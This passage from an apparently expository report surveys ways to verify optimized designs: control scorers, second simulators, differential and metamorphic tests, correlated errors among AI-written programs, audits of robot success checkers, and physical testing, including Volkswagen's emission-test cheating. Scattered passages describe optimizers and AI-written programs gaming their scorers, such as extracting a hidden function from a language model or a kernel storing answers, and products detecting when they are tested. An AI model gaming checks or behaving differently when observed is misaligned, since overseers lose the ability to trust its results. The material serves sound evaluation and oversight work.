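The threshold has a similar weakness, because the ordinary designs used to set it may be unlike anything the optimizer returns. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of programs that judge robot behaviour, warns that optimizing against such a program inflates the gains it reports and invalidates its calibration. Correcting the program once isn't enough, because further training moves the robot towards behaviour that the program still scores wrongly.

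Language models that check each other's work can also share errors. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a system for economic theory in which one AI model attacks the claims of another, and points out that a flawed lemma accepted by both would go undetected. The system also ran some numerical checks with only one set of random numbers, and at least one of these showed a discrepancy in precision that the write-up didn't discuss enough. Repeating a calculation with new random numbers is the easiest second evaluation to run, but it only tests whether the result depended on the original numbers.

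### Control scorers for molecules

Chemists searching for new drugs often use a machine-learning model as their simulator. Trained on laboratory results, the model predicts the probability that a molecule will be active against a chosen target. An optimizer then looks for molecules with a high predicted probability.

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, tested this practice with three scorers. They split the laboratory data into two parts and trained the optimizer's scorer on the first. They trained one control scorer on the same part but from a different random seed, so it shared any peculiarities of those data, and trained the other control on the second part. Neither control guided the search. During the search, the optimizer's score kept rising, but the control scores fell behind and sometimes declined. This suggested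 that the optimizer was finding molecules that only its own scorer rated highly, and Renz and colleagues proposed stopping the search when the control scores stopped rising.

Langevin and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, gave a different explanation. They first reproduced the result on three drug targets with three search algorithms, running each algorithm ten times. Then they compared the scorers on molecules that no optimizer had produced. They set aside 10 percent of the data as a test set before training, and enlarged it tenfold with close chemical variants because few of its molecules had high scores.

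The scorers already disagreed on these molecules before any search began, because of how the data had been split. The molecules that the optimizer's scorer rated highest also tended to resemble one part of the data more closely than the other. Langevin and colleagues concluded that the predictive models were at fault, rather than the search algorithms. With more suitable models, the optimized molecules scored well on the controls too.

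The reply weakens the claim that the search had discovered special exploits, but the control scorers still gave good reason to doubt the optimizer's score. It also suggests that we could set a better threshold by comparing the winner with unoptimized designs that A scores equally highly, rather than with average designs. If those designs' scores drop as much in B as the winner's does, the search hasn't made the problem worse. But a successful optimizer may reach scores that no unoptimized design comes close to, which leaves nothing to compare the winner with.

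Comparing scorers before a search can prevent wasted work. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) proposes an audit to identify a dangerous verifier before anyone trains an AI model against it. Its experiments use synthetic tasks with an exact evaluator. Most real problems lack one, so a disagreement between scorers shows only that at least one of them is wrong.

### Second simulators for robots and cars

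Robotics researchers have tried building the comparison between simulation and reality into the search. In the "transferability approach", published by Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux in 2013, an evolutionary algorithm looks for controllers that score well in simulation and are also likely to behave the same way on a real robot. A second model predicts the difference between simulation and reality from a small number of real trials. The method found good controllers for a walking robot and a wheeled robot with about ten physical experiments each. But because the prediction guides the search, it is not a held-out check, and a controller could in principle exploit the prediction's errors too.

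Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, compared two independently built car simulators, which they used to test neural networks that keep a car in its lane. BeamNG represents the car as a flexible structure of masses and springs, while Udacity's simulator treats it as a rigid body. The researchers call such a pair "digital siblings".

In this experiment, the optimizer searched in each simulator for roads on which the car would leave its lane, and the researchers then ran those roads in the other simulator. If the car fails on a road in only one simulator, the failure may come from a quirk of that simulator. To filter out such roads, the researchers grouped similar roads and multiplied each group's failure rates in the two simulators, so a group counted as dangerous only if the car failed in both. For one group of roads with three curves, a driving network failed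 in Udacity but not in BeamNG. It didn't fail in the reference simulator either, so combining the results removed a false alarm.

The reference was a "digital twin", a simulator built to match a particular vehicle, in this case a 1:16 scale model car. The study used 10,260 roads, three driving networks and two styles of camera image, giving six comparisons. Failure rates from BeamNG or Udacity alone correlated with the twin's at between 0.34 and 0.73. The two simulators' combined rates correlated better than either simulator's alone in four of the six comparisons, usually by a small margin. In one of these, the correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.65 for BeamNG and 0.58 for Udacity. In another comparison, combining them was worse than using either one, at 0.45 against 0.47 and 0.52.

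BeamNG did better than Udacity in five of the six comparisons, so someone who already knew which simulator to trust would have gained little from adding the other. For everyone else, combining them mainly protects against choosing the worse one. The evidence is also indirect because the twin is a simulator, although an earlier study had found that its steering angles closely matched those of the physical car. The networks had trained on images from all three simulators, so the experiment doesn't show how a system tuned to one simulator performs in another.

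Requiring both simulators to agree on a failure makes sense when choosing which roads to test on a limited budget. But engineers deciding whether the car is safe should investigate a failure in either simulator, because one that appears in only one of them may still happen in reality.

### An objective that both simulators share

If two simulators calculate the same wrong objective, the winning solution will score well in both, however accurate they are. Georgiev and colleagues ran into a simple case of this while searching for a counterexample to Sidorenko's conjecture, an inequality about how often a small network occurs inside a large one. A perfectly uniform network makes the two sides exactly equal, so it scores well but is of no interest. Exact arithmetic would only confirm its score, so they had to add a penalty for networks close to uniform.

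A guessing game in the same paper had a similar flaw. AlphaEvolve wrote programs to identify a hidden mathematical function, and a program could pay to ask a cheap language model questions about it. The best programs phrased their questions so that the language model revealed the function. Their answers were correct, so checking them more precisely would have found nothing wrong. The researchers restricted the language model to answering yes or no.

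*A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* (2026) lists "surrogate misalignment" among the persistent failures of AI-designed molecules. In this failure, the score doesn't faithfully represent the biological effect the chemists want. Control scorers trained on the same kind of laboratory test can't reveal it. If the test measures whether a molecule binds to a protein, the scorers may all correctly predict that it binds, but they won't show that it is toxic.

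A second simulator can expose a missing requirement only if it includes something the first one leaves out. Another sunlight simulator would also give the floating solar panels a high score, but a structural simulator would show that nothing was holding them up. Someone who chooses a structural simulator for this purpose has probably already thought of the missing requirement. A general-purpose physics simulator might help even someone who hasn't, because it normally includes gravity. The panels would fall to the ground, and the resulting heap would score much lower when its sunlight was calculated.

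## Differential testing and tests of known relations

A differential test gives the same input to two or more independently made systems and treats disagreement as a warning. The procedure has four steps:

1. Obtain systems that should do the same job, from people or AI models that have not seen each other's work.
2. Run them on the same inputs, including random ones, unusual ones and whatever the optimizer returned.
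3. Compare the outputs by a rule chosen in advance. For yes-or-no answers any difference counts, but measurements need a tolerance.
4. Investigate the disagreements. Some come from rounding or from inputs that never occur in practice, and others reveal a mistake in one of the systems.

Running a winning design through a second simulator is a differential test. Engineers have also built differential tests into machines. On the Airbus A310, two programs on different microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. It didn't need to identify which program was wrong, because the crew could fly and land safely without the system. Similarly, someone who can do without an optimizer's solution can discard it when two simulators disagree, without finding out which one is wrong.

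### Two versions of one specification

Differential testing also works on specifications. Two teams formalize the same informal problem separately, producing S₁ and S₂. If S₁ accepts a solution x and S₂ rejects it, we can tell without understanding x that at least one of the specifications is wrong, because the intended specification T must either accept or reject x.

Before any optimizer runs, a solver can compare short formal specifications by searching for an x that satisfies S₁ but not S₂, or S₂ but not S₁. If it proves that no such x exists, the two specifications are equivalent. Such proofs are rarely possible for simulators and test suites, but S₂ can still serve as a held-out check on the optimized solution.

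Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 formalize each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine five times, then used a solver to compare the versions. The versions were not all equivalent for twelve of the requirements. In one case, the document set one air-detection threshold for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and another for "200 to 400 mL/min", and the versions differed at exactly 200. An engineer who knows the machine can decide which threshold should apply there without reading any logic.

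In this system, the model rewrites an ambiguous requirement until all five versions agree, and then shows the new wording to a person. The versions came to agree for all 12 requirements. The model now reads each requirement consistently, but its reading may not be the one the machine's designers wanted, so the person's review is still necessary.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

As with second simulators, a comparison misses any mistake that both systems share. In the 1980s this was a practical concern for "N-version programming", in which several teams write the same program and the versions vote on each output. Estimates of its reliability often assumed that the versions would fail independently.

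Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested that assumption. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. They worked from the same document and were told not to discuss it. The program had to check radar points against 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor, giving 241 yes-or-no results in all. Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same common mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program.

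The programs were good. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07 percent. If program i fails with probability pᵢ and failures are independent, the chance that two or more of the N programs fail on the same input is

1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ = ∏(1 − pᵢ) and P₁ = P₀ · Σ pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ).

If P₀ is the chance that no program fails on an input and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does, the chance of a joint failure is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the measured failure rates, this formula predicts about 127 joint failures in a million inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, and eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

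Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not with the limited precision the program had to use. Others forgot that three points lie on a line both when the angle they form is 0 degrees and when it is 180. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that different people go wrong in the same places. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug.

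Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programming had been casual and the testing too light, and that their own experiments had produced different results. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that those experiments had never tested independence. The critics had counted identical faults, but programs can also fail together because of different faults. A NASA group that included one of the critics did test independence, using 20 programs written by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and also rejected it.

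Another objection matters more for differential testing than for voting. Mark Joseph complained that the experiment counted a joint failure even when the programs gave different wrong answers. A vote can't produce a correct result in that case, but comparing the outputs would still reveal a fault. The 1,255 joint failures are therefore an upper limit on the number of inputs where two failing programs gave the same wrong answer.

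Despite the shared mistakes, groups of three versions had an average failure rate of 0.004 percent, about a seventeenth of the rate for single programs.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

AI models make it easy to produce extra versions, but the models learn from much of the same text. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 69 combinations of coding agent, underlying model and programming language. Of the 48 programs that passed the 200 initial tests, 27 never failed on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with a prediction of 115.

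Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. Two of the conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. The points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 2, but the circle through all three has a radius of 2.5. A faulty program would therefore report that they don't fit inside a circle of radius 2.2. Faulty programs written in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs, as 81 of 146 such pairs did. Voting still helped, as it had in 1986, and cut the average from 387 to 131 failures per million.

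*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a broader study of 12 models and 224 contest problems. On ordinary inputs, 66 percent of pairs of programs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict, rising to 72 percent on edge cases. A vote among five programs achieved 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, or 24 percent when all five came from the same model. Differences in test difficulty may explain part of the overlap, but comparing programs' outputs misses a shared mistake whatever its cause.

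It is unclear whether better models will make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend after correcting for accuracy. Nogueira and colleagues found instead that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The first two studies used mainly benchmark questions and the third used programs, which may explain the difference.

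Comparing models' answers can reveal errors that a majority vote misses. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, and a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, less than the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4 percent, so some model disagreed with the majority on at least about nine tenths of the questions that the vote got wrong. Treating any disagreement as a warning would have flagged all of those questions, but also every question that only one weak model got wrong.

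*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how often wrong specifications agree. In the study, small models from OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen family repeatedly formalized programming tasks. When two specifications from the same model were both wrong, they were equivalent 25 percent of the time on one benchmark and 10 percent on a harder one. Comparing the two specifications would have missed the errors only in those cases.

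One task asks for the last position at which a number in a list is smaller than the number before it, or −1 if there is none. Of 30 specifications that a Qwen model wrote for this task, eight wrongly accepted −1 for every list. Only five were correct, so a vote would have chosen the wrong specification.

Dai and colleagues tried to make the errors more independent by having the model write each specification in two specially built notations. Both could express the same conditions, but their formulas had different shapes, so the model couldn't copy the structure of one answer into the other. They accepted a specification only if a solver proved the two versions equivalent. Wrong pairs now matched 22 and 6 percent of the time, a modest improvement. The accepted specifications were correct more often than those chosen by voting, but between 19 and 50 percent still failed the researchers' correctness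 tests, depending on the model and benchmark. For most tasks, the method accepted no specification.

### Patches that pass the same tests

In software repair, a disagreement can be hard to interpret. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives AI systems real bug reports and tests the patches they write. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) introduces PatchDiff, a tool that looks for inputs on which an AI patch that passes these tests behaves differently from the human developer's patch.

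*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews the results for 877 passing patches from three systems. When researchers ran all the developers' tests, including those the benchmark leaves out, 68 patches failed. PatchDiff flagged 260 patches. Of these, 215 had passed every developer test and 45 had failed, so PatchDiff detected about 66 percent of the patches that the tests showed to be wrong and missed the other 23.

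The researchers also examined 77 patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and four to be correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51, so the share of wrong patches could be anywhere from 29 to 95 percent. Patches can be hard to judge because a bug report often doesn't mention the input on which two patches differ, and the developer's patch may have changed some behaviour by accident. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) avoids relying on a single reference by collecting several correct and several incorrect patches for each bug, so that a test suite loses credit for rejecting a correct one.

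### An audit of robot success checkers

Disagreements are easier to settle when people can see the result. For example, researchers compare robot-control programs in simulated kitchens and workshops, where a short program called a success checker checks whether the robot has done what the instruction asked. Developers often test the success checker on a scripted expert, which shows only that the checker accepts one way of doing the task.

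In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the checker with the instruction in each of 142 tasks. A language model first described what had to be true at the end of the task, using only the instruction, and then what the checker would accept, using only the code. Where the two descriptions differed, the model set up a situation in the simulator to expose the difference and ran the original checker on it. Another model then judged pictures of the scene without seeing the code.

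In one task, the robot had to put a computer mouse on a stand. The checker tested whether the mouse was within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and whether the gripper had received the command to open. It ignored height, so it reported success while the gripper was still holding the mouse 21 cm above the stand.

The audit found 61 defects in 49 tasks. Forty were phantom successes, in which the checker accepted an unfinished task, and 21 were silent failures, in which it rejected a finished one. Two people examined all 61 and confirmed them all. Reviewing the pictures was essential, because about two thirds of the 183 situations in which the checker behaved as predicted were not valid defects. On average, the audit cost 78 cents and took 18 minutes per task.

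Song and colleagues then repaired the checkers and rescored published robot-control programs on the same runs. The ranges below cover the different control programs:

| Benchmark | Tasks rescored | Reported successes reversed | Reported failures reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | All 50 | 3.3–10.2% | 0–3.9% |
| RoboCasa365 | 13 with known defects | 0–12.5% | 0–2.2% |
| RoboDojo | 11 with known defects | 0% | 1.0–13.0% |

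The RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo figures would be lower if they covered every task, but all the figures leave out any defects that the audit missed. The errors were concentrated in a few tasks. In the bell-ringing task, one control program's success rate fell from 95 to 20 percent because its gripper usually stopped just above the bell without touching it.

### Tests of known relations

A metamorphic test can be used when there is no second system to compare with and nobody knows the right answer. It changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks for that effect. For example, rotating a whole scene, including the sun, shouldn't change how much light a roof collects. Similarly, renaming the variables in a formal specification shouldn't change which solutions it accepts.

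Changing the units can expose an exploit like the one in the solar-cell search, where light passed through panels stacked almost on top of one another. Imagine a simulator that ignores any surface within 0.001 units of the panel it is checking, a common precaution to stop a panel from shading itself. The sun is directly overhead and delivers 1 kilowatt per square metre. Both designs have two flat panels of one square metre each:

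- In the exploit, one panel lies exactly above the other with a gap of 0.0005 metres.
- In the sound design, the upper panel is half a metre higher and half a metre to one side, so it shades half of the lower one.

The tester runs both designs in metres, converts the coordinates and the strength of the sunlight to millimetres, and runs them again without changing the simulator's code.

| Design | Result in metres | Result in millimetres |
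|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 2 kW | 1 kW |
| Sound design | 1.5 kW | 1.5 kW |

With lengths in metres, the exploit's gap is 0.0005, which is below the simulator's limit of 0.001, so the simulator leaves out the upper panel's shadow and counts both panels as fully lit. With lengths in millimetres, the gap is 0.5, so the simulator includes the shadow on the lower panel. The sound design's result doesn't change, because its gap is far above the limit in either unit.

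Rotating the scene would not have caught this exploit, because the gap stays the same, but a conservation check would have. A roof can't collect more sunlight than would otherwise have reached the ground in its shadow. The exploit's shadow covers one square metre, so its limit is 1 kW and its result of 2 kW is impossible. The sound design's shadow covers 1.5 square metres, and its result is exactly at the limit of 1.5 kW. The tester should calculate the shadow with separate code, because otherwise the same error could affect both the limit and the result.

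Known relations can also test a measurement. Replacing a GPU program's inputs with new numbers of the same kind should hardly change its running time. The kernel in Luo and colleagues' work that stored its answers would run much slower on the new inputs, whereas a kernel that computes its answers on every run normally would not.

*PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) used two relations from physics to test four simulation engines, including Google's Brax and NVIDIA's Warp. The first was that two different starting states under the same forces should never lead to the same final state. The second involved gradients, which the engines calculate to show how a small change in the starting state affects the final state. The test changed the starting state slightly, then followed the gradients to reduce the difference in the final state, which should have shrunk to zero. About 20 days of testing found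 5,932 inputs that produced errors, but the number of separate bugs is probably much smaller, since many inputs can trigger the same one. The developers had fixed two bugs by the time the paper appeared.

The first relation holds only without friction or chaotic motion. With friction, two blocks that start in different places at different speeds can come to rest at the same spot, so a correct engine would fail the test.

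Choosing a valid relation requires knowledge of the problem. One of the RoboDojo checkers rejected a digit 8 that the robot had placed upside down, although an 8 looks the same after a half turn. Running the checker on both orientations would have exposed the mistake. The same test would be wrong for a 6, because a half turn makes it a 9.

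## Building and measuring the solution

A solar roof that scores well in two simulators and breaks no known physical law may still collapse when someone builds it. Building the roof removes the simulators' errors, because real light and gravity replace the equations, and people can measure how it performs without understanding the design. But they still choose the objective, the measuring instruments and the test conditions, and a mistake in any of these can let an exploit pass even on real hardware.

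Engineers usually test in stages, so that they find most flaws while failure is still cheap.

| Stage | Flaws it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Build a prototype | Shapes that nobody can manufacture accurately |
| Test it under the specified conditions | Errors in the simulator |
| Repeat with other instruments, copies and surroundings | Faulty measurements, or dependence on one copy or one room |
| Install it in the complete system | Missing requirements about neighbouring parts |
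| Let a few people use it, with monitoring and a way to withdraw it | Conditions that the testers didn't think of |
| Extend its use and keep monitoring | Rare failures and slow damage |

AI companies also release models in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says that, at the US government's request, the company gave a small group of trusted partners access to the model before its general release. A limited release reveals a flaw only if someone measures what is going wrong.

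### An antenna that worked when built

In March 2006 NASA launched three satellites for its Space Technology 5 mission. One of their antennas was a strangely bent wire that an evolutionary algorithm had designed. Linden, Hornby and colleagues, who ran the search, thought an expert was unlikely to produce such a shape.

The first antenna design had four identical branching arms and met the original requirement of a strong enough signal between 40 and 80 degrees from the vertical. While it was going through flight-qualification tests, the mission moved to a lower orbit, and the antenna now also had to work within 40 degrees of the vertical. The design became unacceptable because its four-way symmetry cancelled the signal directly overhead, a problem that further tests against the original requirement would not have revealed.

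The team switched to a single arm. They also ruled out branches, because they had struggled to build branching prototypes precisely enough. Within a month they had a new prototype, and measurements in a chamber that absorbs stray radio waves confirmed that it met the requirements. On a mock-up of the satellite, two conventional antennas achieved 38 percent efficiency, one conventional and one evolved antenna together achieved 80 percent, and two evolved antennas achieved 93 percent. The satellites then worked throughout their mission.

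Antennas suit this approach because engineers can specify the signal strength they want in particular directions and measure it directly. Even so, when Linden and colleagues designed an antenna for another NASA satellite, they set the search target at a gain of 15.25 decibels, above the required 15, because simulations are never completely accurate.

### A circuit that depended on its chip

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Adrian Thompson (1997) used an evolutionary algorithm to configure one corner of a real chip to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The algorithm scored each circuit by its measured output, without a simulator. After 5,000 generations, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly and used only 32 of the 100 available cells. Some of those cells had no wired path to the output, yet holding them at a constant value made the circuit perform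 worse. Thompson suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects.

Changing the conditions showed the circuit's limits without explaining any of this. Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a cold evening. The circuit worked over the 10 °C range that the chip had experienced during the search, but made errors at 23.5 and 43 °C. When Thompson moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. Gordon and Bentley add in *On Evolvable Hardware* that the circuit didn't transfer properly to other chips of the same model.

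This is a good circuit for someone who needs only that chip at that temperature, but the specification left out a manufacturer's need for it to work on other chips and at other temperatures. Thompson later continued the search on five chips held at the limits of temperature, supply voltage and other conditions. According to Gordon and Bentley, some robustness evolved in four of five cases. Because those chips and conditions guided the search, they can no longer serve as a held-out check, and a tester needs different ones to find out how far the robustness extends.

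### Faulty instruments

The evolved "oscillator" that was really a radio receiver also ran on real hardware. Bird and Layzell explain in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that the scoring rewarded a strong output, even noise, because a network of transistors is very unlikely to start oscillating by chance and the search needed something to build on.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1 percent of the target frequency and with an output of at least 100 millivolts. The false ones put out only 10 to 50 millivolts, and their frequency fluctuated rapidly, which was obvious on an oscilloscope. Anyone could have separated the two groups by measuring for longer than the two milliseconds used for scoring, without knowing how either kind of circuit worked.

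A measuring instrument can also become part of the solution. In earlier experiments, some circuits used the attached oscilloscope as a path to ground and stopped working when someone unplugged it. Other oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by as much as 30 percent. Unplugging equipment and swapping parts are therefore easy checks that don't require understanding the circuit.

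*Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports a different measurement error, called aliasing. If an instrument takes 1,000 readings a second, a 900 Hz signal produces the same pattern of readings as a 100 Hz signal. The evolved circuits scored well by oscillating at a multiple of the target frequency. Taking readings at a different rate would have revealed the difference.

Physical tests can also keep people from rejecting a working design because it fails in simulation. Bird and Layzell simulated their working oscillators, including the stray electrical effects they expected in the hardware, but the simulated circuits didn't oscillate.

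### Laboratory tests of AI-designed molecules

In biology, software often can't tell good designs from bad ones, so they have to be tested in the laboratory. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026), AI agents designed aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold up and stick to a chosen protein. In each of three rounds, the laboratory mixed about 1,000 designs with magnetic beads coated in the protein, pulled the beads out, and sequenced the strands that came with them. The table shows how many of the new designs showed statistically significant binding to the protein, after a correction for strands that stick to bare beads.

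| Round | Thrombin, a clotting protein | Myoglobin, a muscle protein |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 167 | 20 of 196 (10%) |
| 2 | 54 of 208 (26%) | 9 of 244 (4%) |
| 3 | 131 of 311 (42%) | 184 of 549 (34%) |

Even in the last round, 58 percent of the thrombin designs and 66 percent of the myoglobin designs failed. None of the random control sequences passed.

The first-round thrombin designs failed because the specification was missing a requirement. Every strand in the test carries standard end sections that let the laboratory copy it, and the designed middle sections stuck to these ends instead of folding properly.

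The second round for myoglobin shows why controls matter. Many of the designs were sticky, but they seemed to be improving because, before the correction for bare beads, the share of strands that the pulldown at least doubled rose from 6.5 to 12.4 percent. In a comparison with other proteins, 72 of 89 binders also stuck to something other than myoglobin, and nearly all of these shared one kind of fold. The agents identified the problem from the sequencing data and mostly abandoned that fold. In the third round, 72 percent of the myoglobin binders in the comparison stuck only to myoglobin.

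Software could not have replaced these tests. Cutts and colleagues tried 12 computational scores on the third round's myoglobin designs, and ten did about as well as chance or worse at ranking binders above non-binders. The two useful scores measured only how well the DNA folded and took no account of the protein.

A significant result in this test also doesn't mean a molecule is useful. When the researchers measured eight thrombin designs individually, only improved versions of published aptamers bound well. The entirely new designs bound weakly.

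Designed proteins also have high failure rates. *ProtDBench* (2026) compared a software filter with laboratory results for AI-designed proteins that had already passed another filter. Depending on the target, 38 to 70 percent of the designs that passed both filters failed to bind in the laboratory.

### Volkswagen's diesel engines

A product can also pass an accurate physical test because its makers know exactly what the test will be. American regulators measured a car's exhaust in a laboratory while the car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognize that sequence. According to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the car kept its nitrogen oxide emissions within the limit during the test, but on the road it reduced its emission controls and emitted up to 40 times the limit.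 Volkswagen sold about 590,000 such vehicles in the United States. The department's *Volkswagen Engineer Pleads Guilty* records that one engineer, Liang, admitted helping to design the software to cheat the tests.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them around California. The International Council on Clean Transportation commissioned the study. A timeline from CAFEE (2019), the university's emissions centre, indicates that the council wanted to show European legislators that low NOx emissions were feasible.

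*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that two of the cars passed the official laboratory test, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams of NOx per kilometre against a limit of about 0.04. Over five road routes, the first emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the second 5 to 20 times. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both engines as Volkswagen's.

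The researchers could see that something was wrong without knowing anything about the software, but finding out why took much longer. Regulators questioned Volkswagen for more than 18 months, while employees supplied data meant to suggest innocent mechanical problems. The company's engineers admitted the deception in September 2015.

A large difference between laboratory and road emissions doesn't by itself prove cheating. The third car in the study met the limit on most routes but exceeded it about tenfold on steep rural roads. *Inadequate Diesel Vehicle Testing Results in 38,000 Global Fatalities Annually* (Dawid, 2017) describes research that attributed much of the excess pollution from diesel vehicles to inadequate tests. A test that leaves out hills can miss high emissions on them even if nobody designed the car to exploit the test.

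### What a run of clean trials shows

Suppose a product fails in a share p of uses and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the upper 95 percent bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials the bound is about 1 percent, because a product with a higher failure rate would get through 300 trials without a failure less than 5 percent of the time. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons when more than 30 patients have had an operation without a particular complication.

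The trials have to be independent with respect to the flaw being measured. If engineers test each of ten chips 30 times, they have 300 trials but only ten chips, so the bound on the share of chips with a manufacturing fault is about 26 percent rather than 1 percent. The trials also have to resemble actual use. A Volkswagen could have passed the laboratory test 300 times in a row and still exceeded the limit on nearly every ordinary drive.

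Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using the upper bound as a cautious estimate may backfire when later decisions depend on it. For example, if a new valve has no failures in 300 trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 percent. That doesn't mean it is worse than an old valve that fails 0.5 percent of the time. They recommend combining the trial results with what people already knew.

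A clean test result can be less reassuring when failures are rare. Suppose past experience suggests a 10 percent chance that an optimized design has a hidden flaw that causes one failure in 1,000 uses. A design with that flaw would pass 300 trials about 74 percent of the time, so a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw only from 10 to 7.6 percent. After 3,000 clean trials, the chance would be about 0.5 percent.

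### Harm that ordinary tests miss

Some damage takes years to appear, so adding more short trials doesn't help. For example, Volkswagen introduced the software in its 2009 models, and hardware failures began around 2012. Its engineers suspected that the low-emission mode was putting extra stress on the exhaust system. Engineers can speed up ageing with heat or heavy use, but then they rely on a model of how the product ages, and that model may be wrong.

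Other tests are themselves dangerous. The neural network that controlled plasma in a fusion reactor strained the real machine during the experiment. In surgery, every trial is done on a patient, so reducing the upper bound on the rate of a fatal complication to one in 1,000 means operating on about 3,000 people. Testers can start with separate parts, scale models or reduced power, but they then have to assume that the full system will behave the same way.

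Side effects are easy to miss because a test records only what someone decided to measure. IEEE Spectrum's *Engineers Evolve Transistors for Next-Gen Chips* describes evolved circuits that may do their job but cause a short circuit or use vast amounts of power. Routinely measuring power, heat, noise and waste would catch many such problems, even ones nobody expected from that design.

The West Virginia researchers counted exhaust particles, although American rules set no limit on their number. In two of the cars, the count rose a hundredfold to a thousandfold and exceeded the European limit whenever the exhaust filter cleaned itself. One car's filter cleaned itself about every 756 kilometres, so most short trips would not have included a cleaning.

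An optimizer may also produce far more designs than anyone can build. Cutts and colleagues could test 1,000 at a time, for about $3 each, because each strand's sequence identifies it in the mixture. Antennas and reactors can't be tested together this way. Testing a random sample can show roughly how many designs are faulty, but not which ones, so someone still has to choose which designs to examine individually.

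### Varied and unannounced conditions

The case for varying the conditions is partly arithmetic. If a design fails in a share q of the conditions it will meet, then k conditions chosen at random will include at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If a flaw appears in 20 percent of conditions, testing ten random conditions catches it 89 percent of the time. Repeating one fixed condition ten times catches it only if the flaw appears in that condition. One of the Volkswagens met the emissions limit on flat highways in cruise control, but it averaged six times the limit over nearly 4,000 kilometres of highway driving. A team that had tested it only on flat highways might have approved it.

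Keeping the details of a test secret matters if the product can sense its surroundings and respond to them, or if its makers can adjust it to suit the test. Announcing the date of a solar roof's inspection makes no difference, because the roof can't detect the inspection. A car's software can detect a test. In 2014 Volkswagen's engineers activated a feature that used the angle of the steering wheel to help detect when a car was on rollers. Keeping the sequence of speeds secret might not have prevented this detection, but testing the car on an ordinary road would have.

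Regulators have adopted road tests for this reason. By late 2014, a European working group was preparing to make them part of the approval process, and the ICCT, the council behind the West Virginia study, had assembled data from 97 trips in 15 diesel cars (ICCT, 2014). Volkswagen's settlement with the US government also requires it to test its vehicles with portable instruments.

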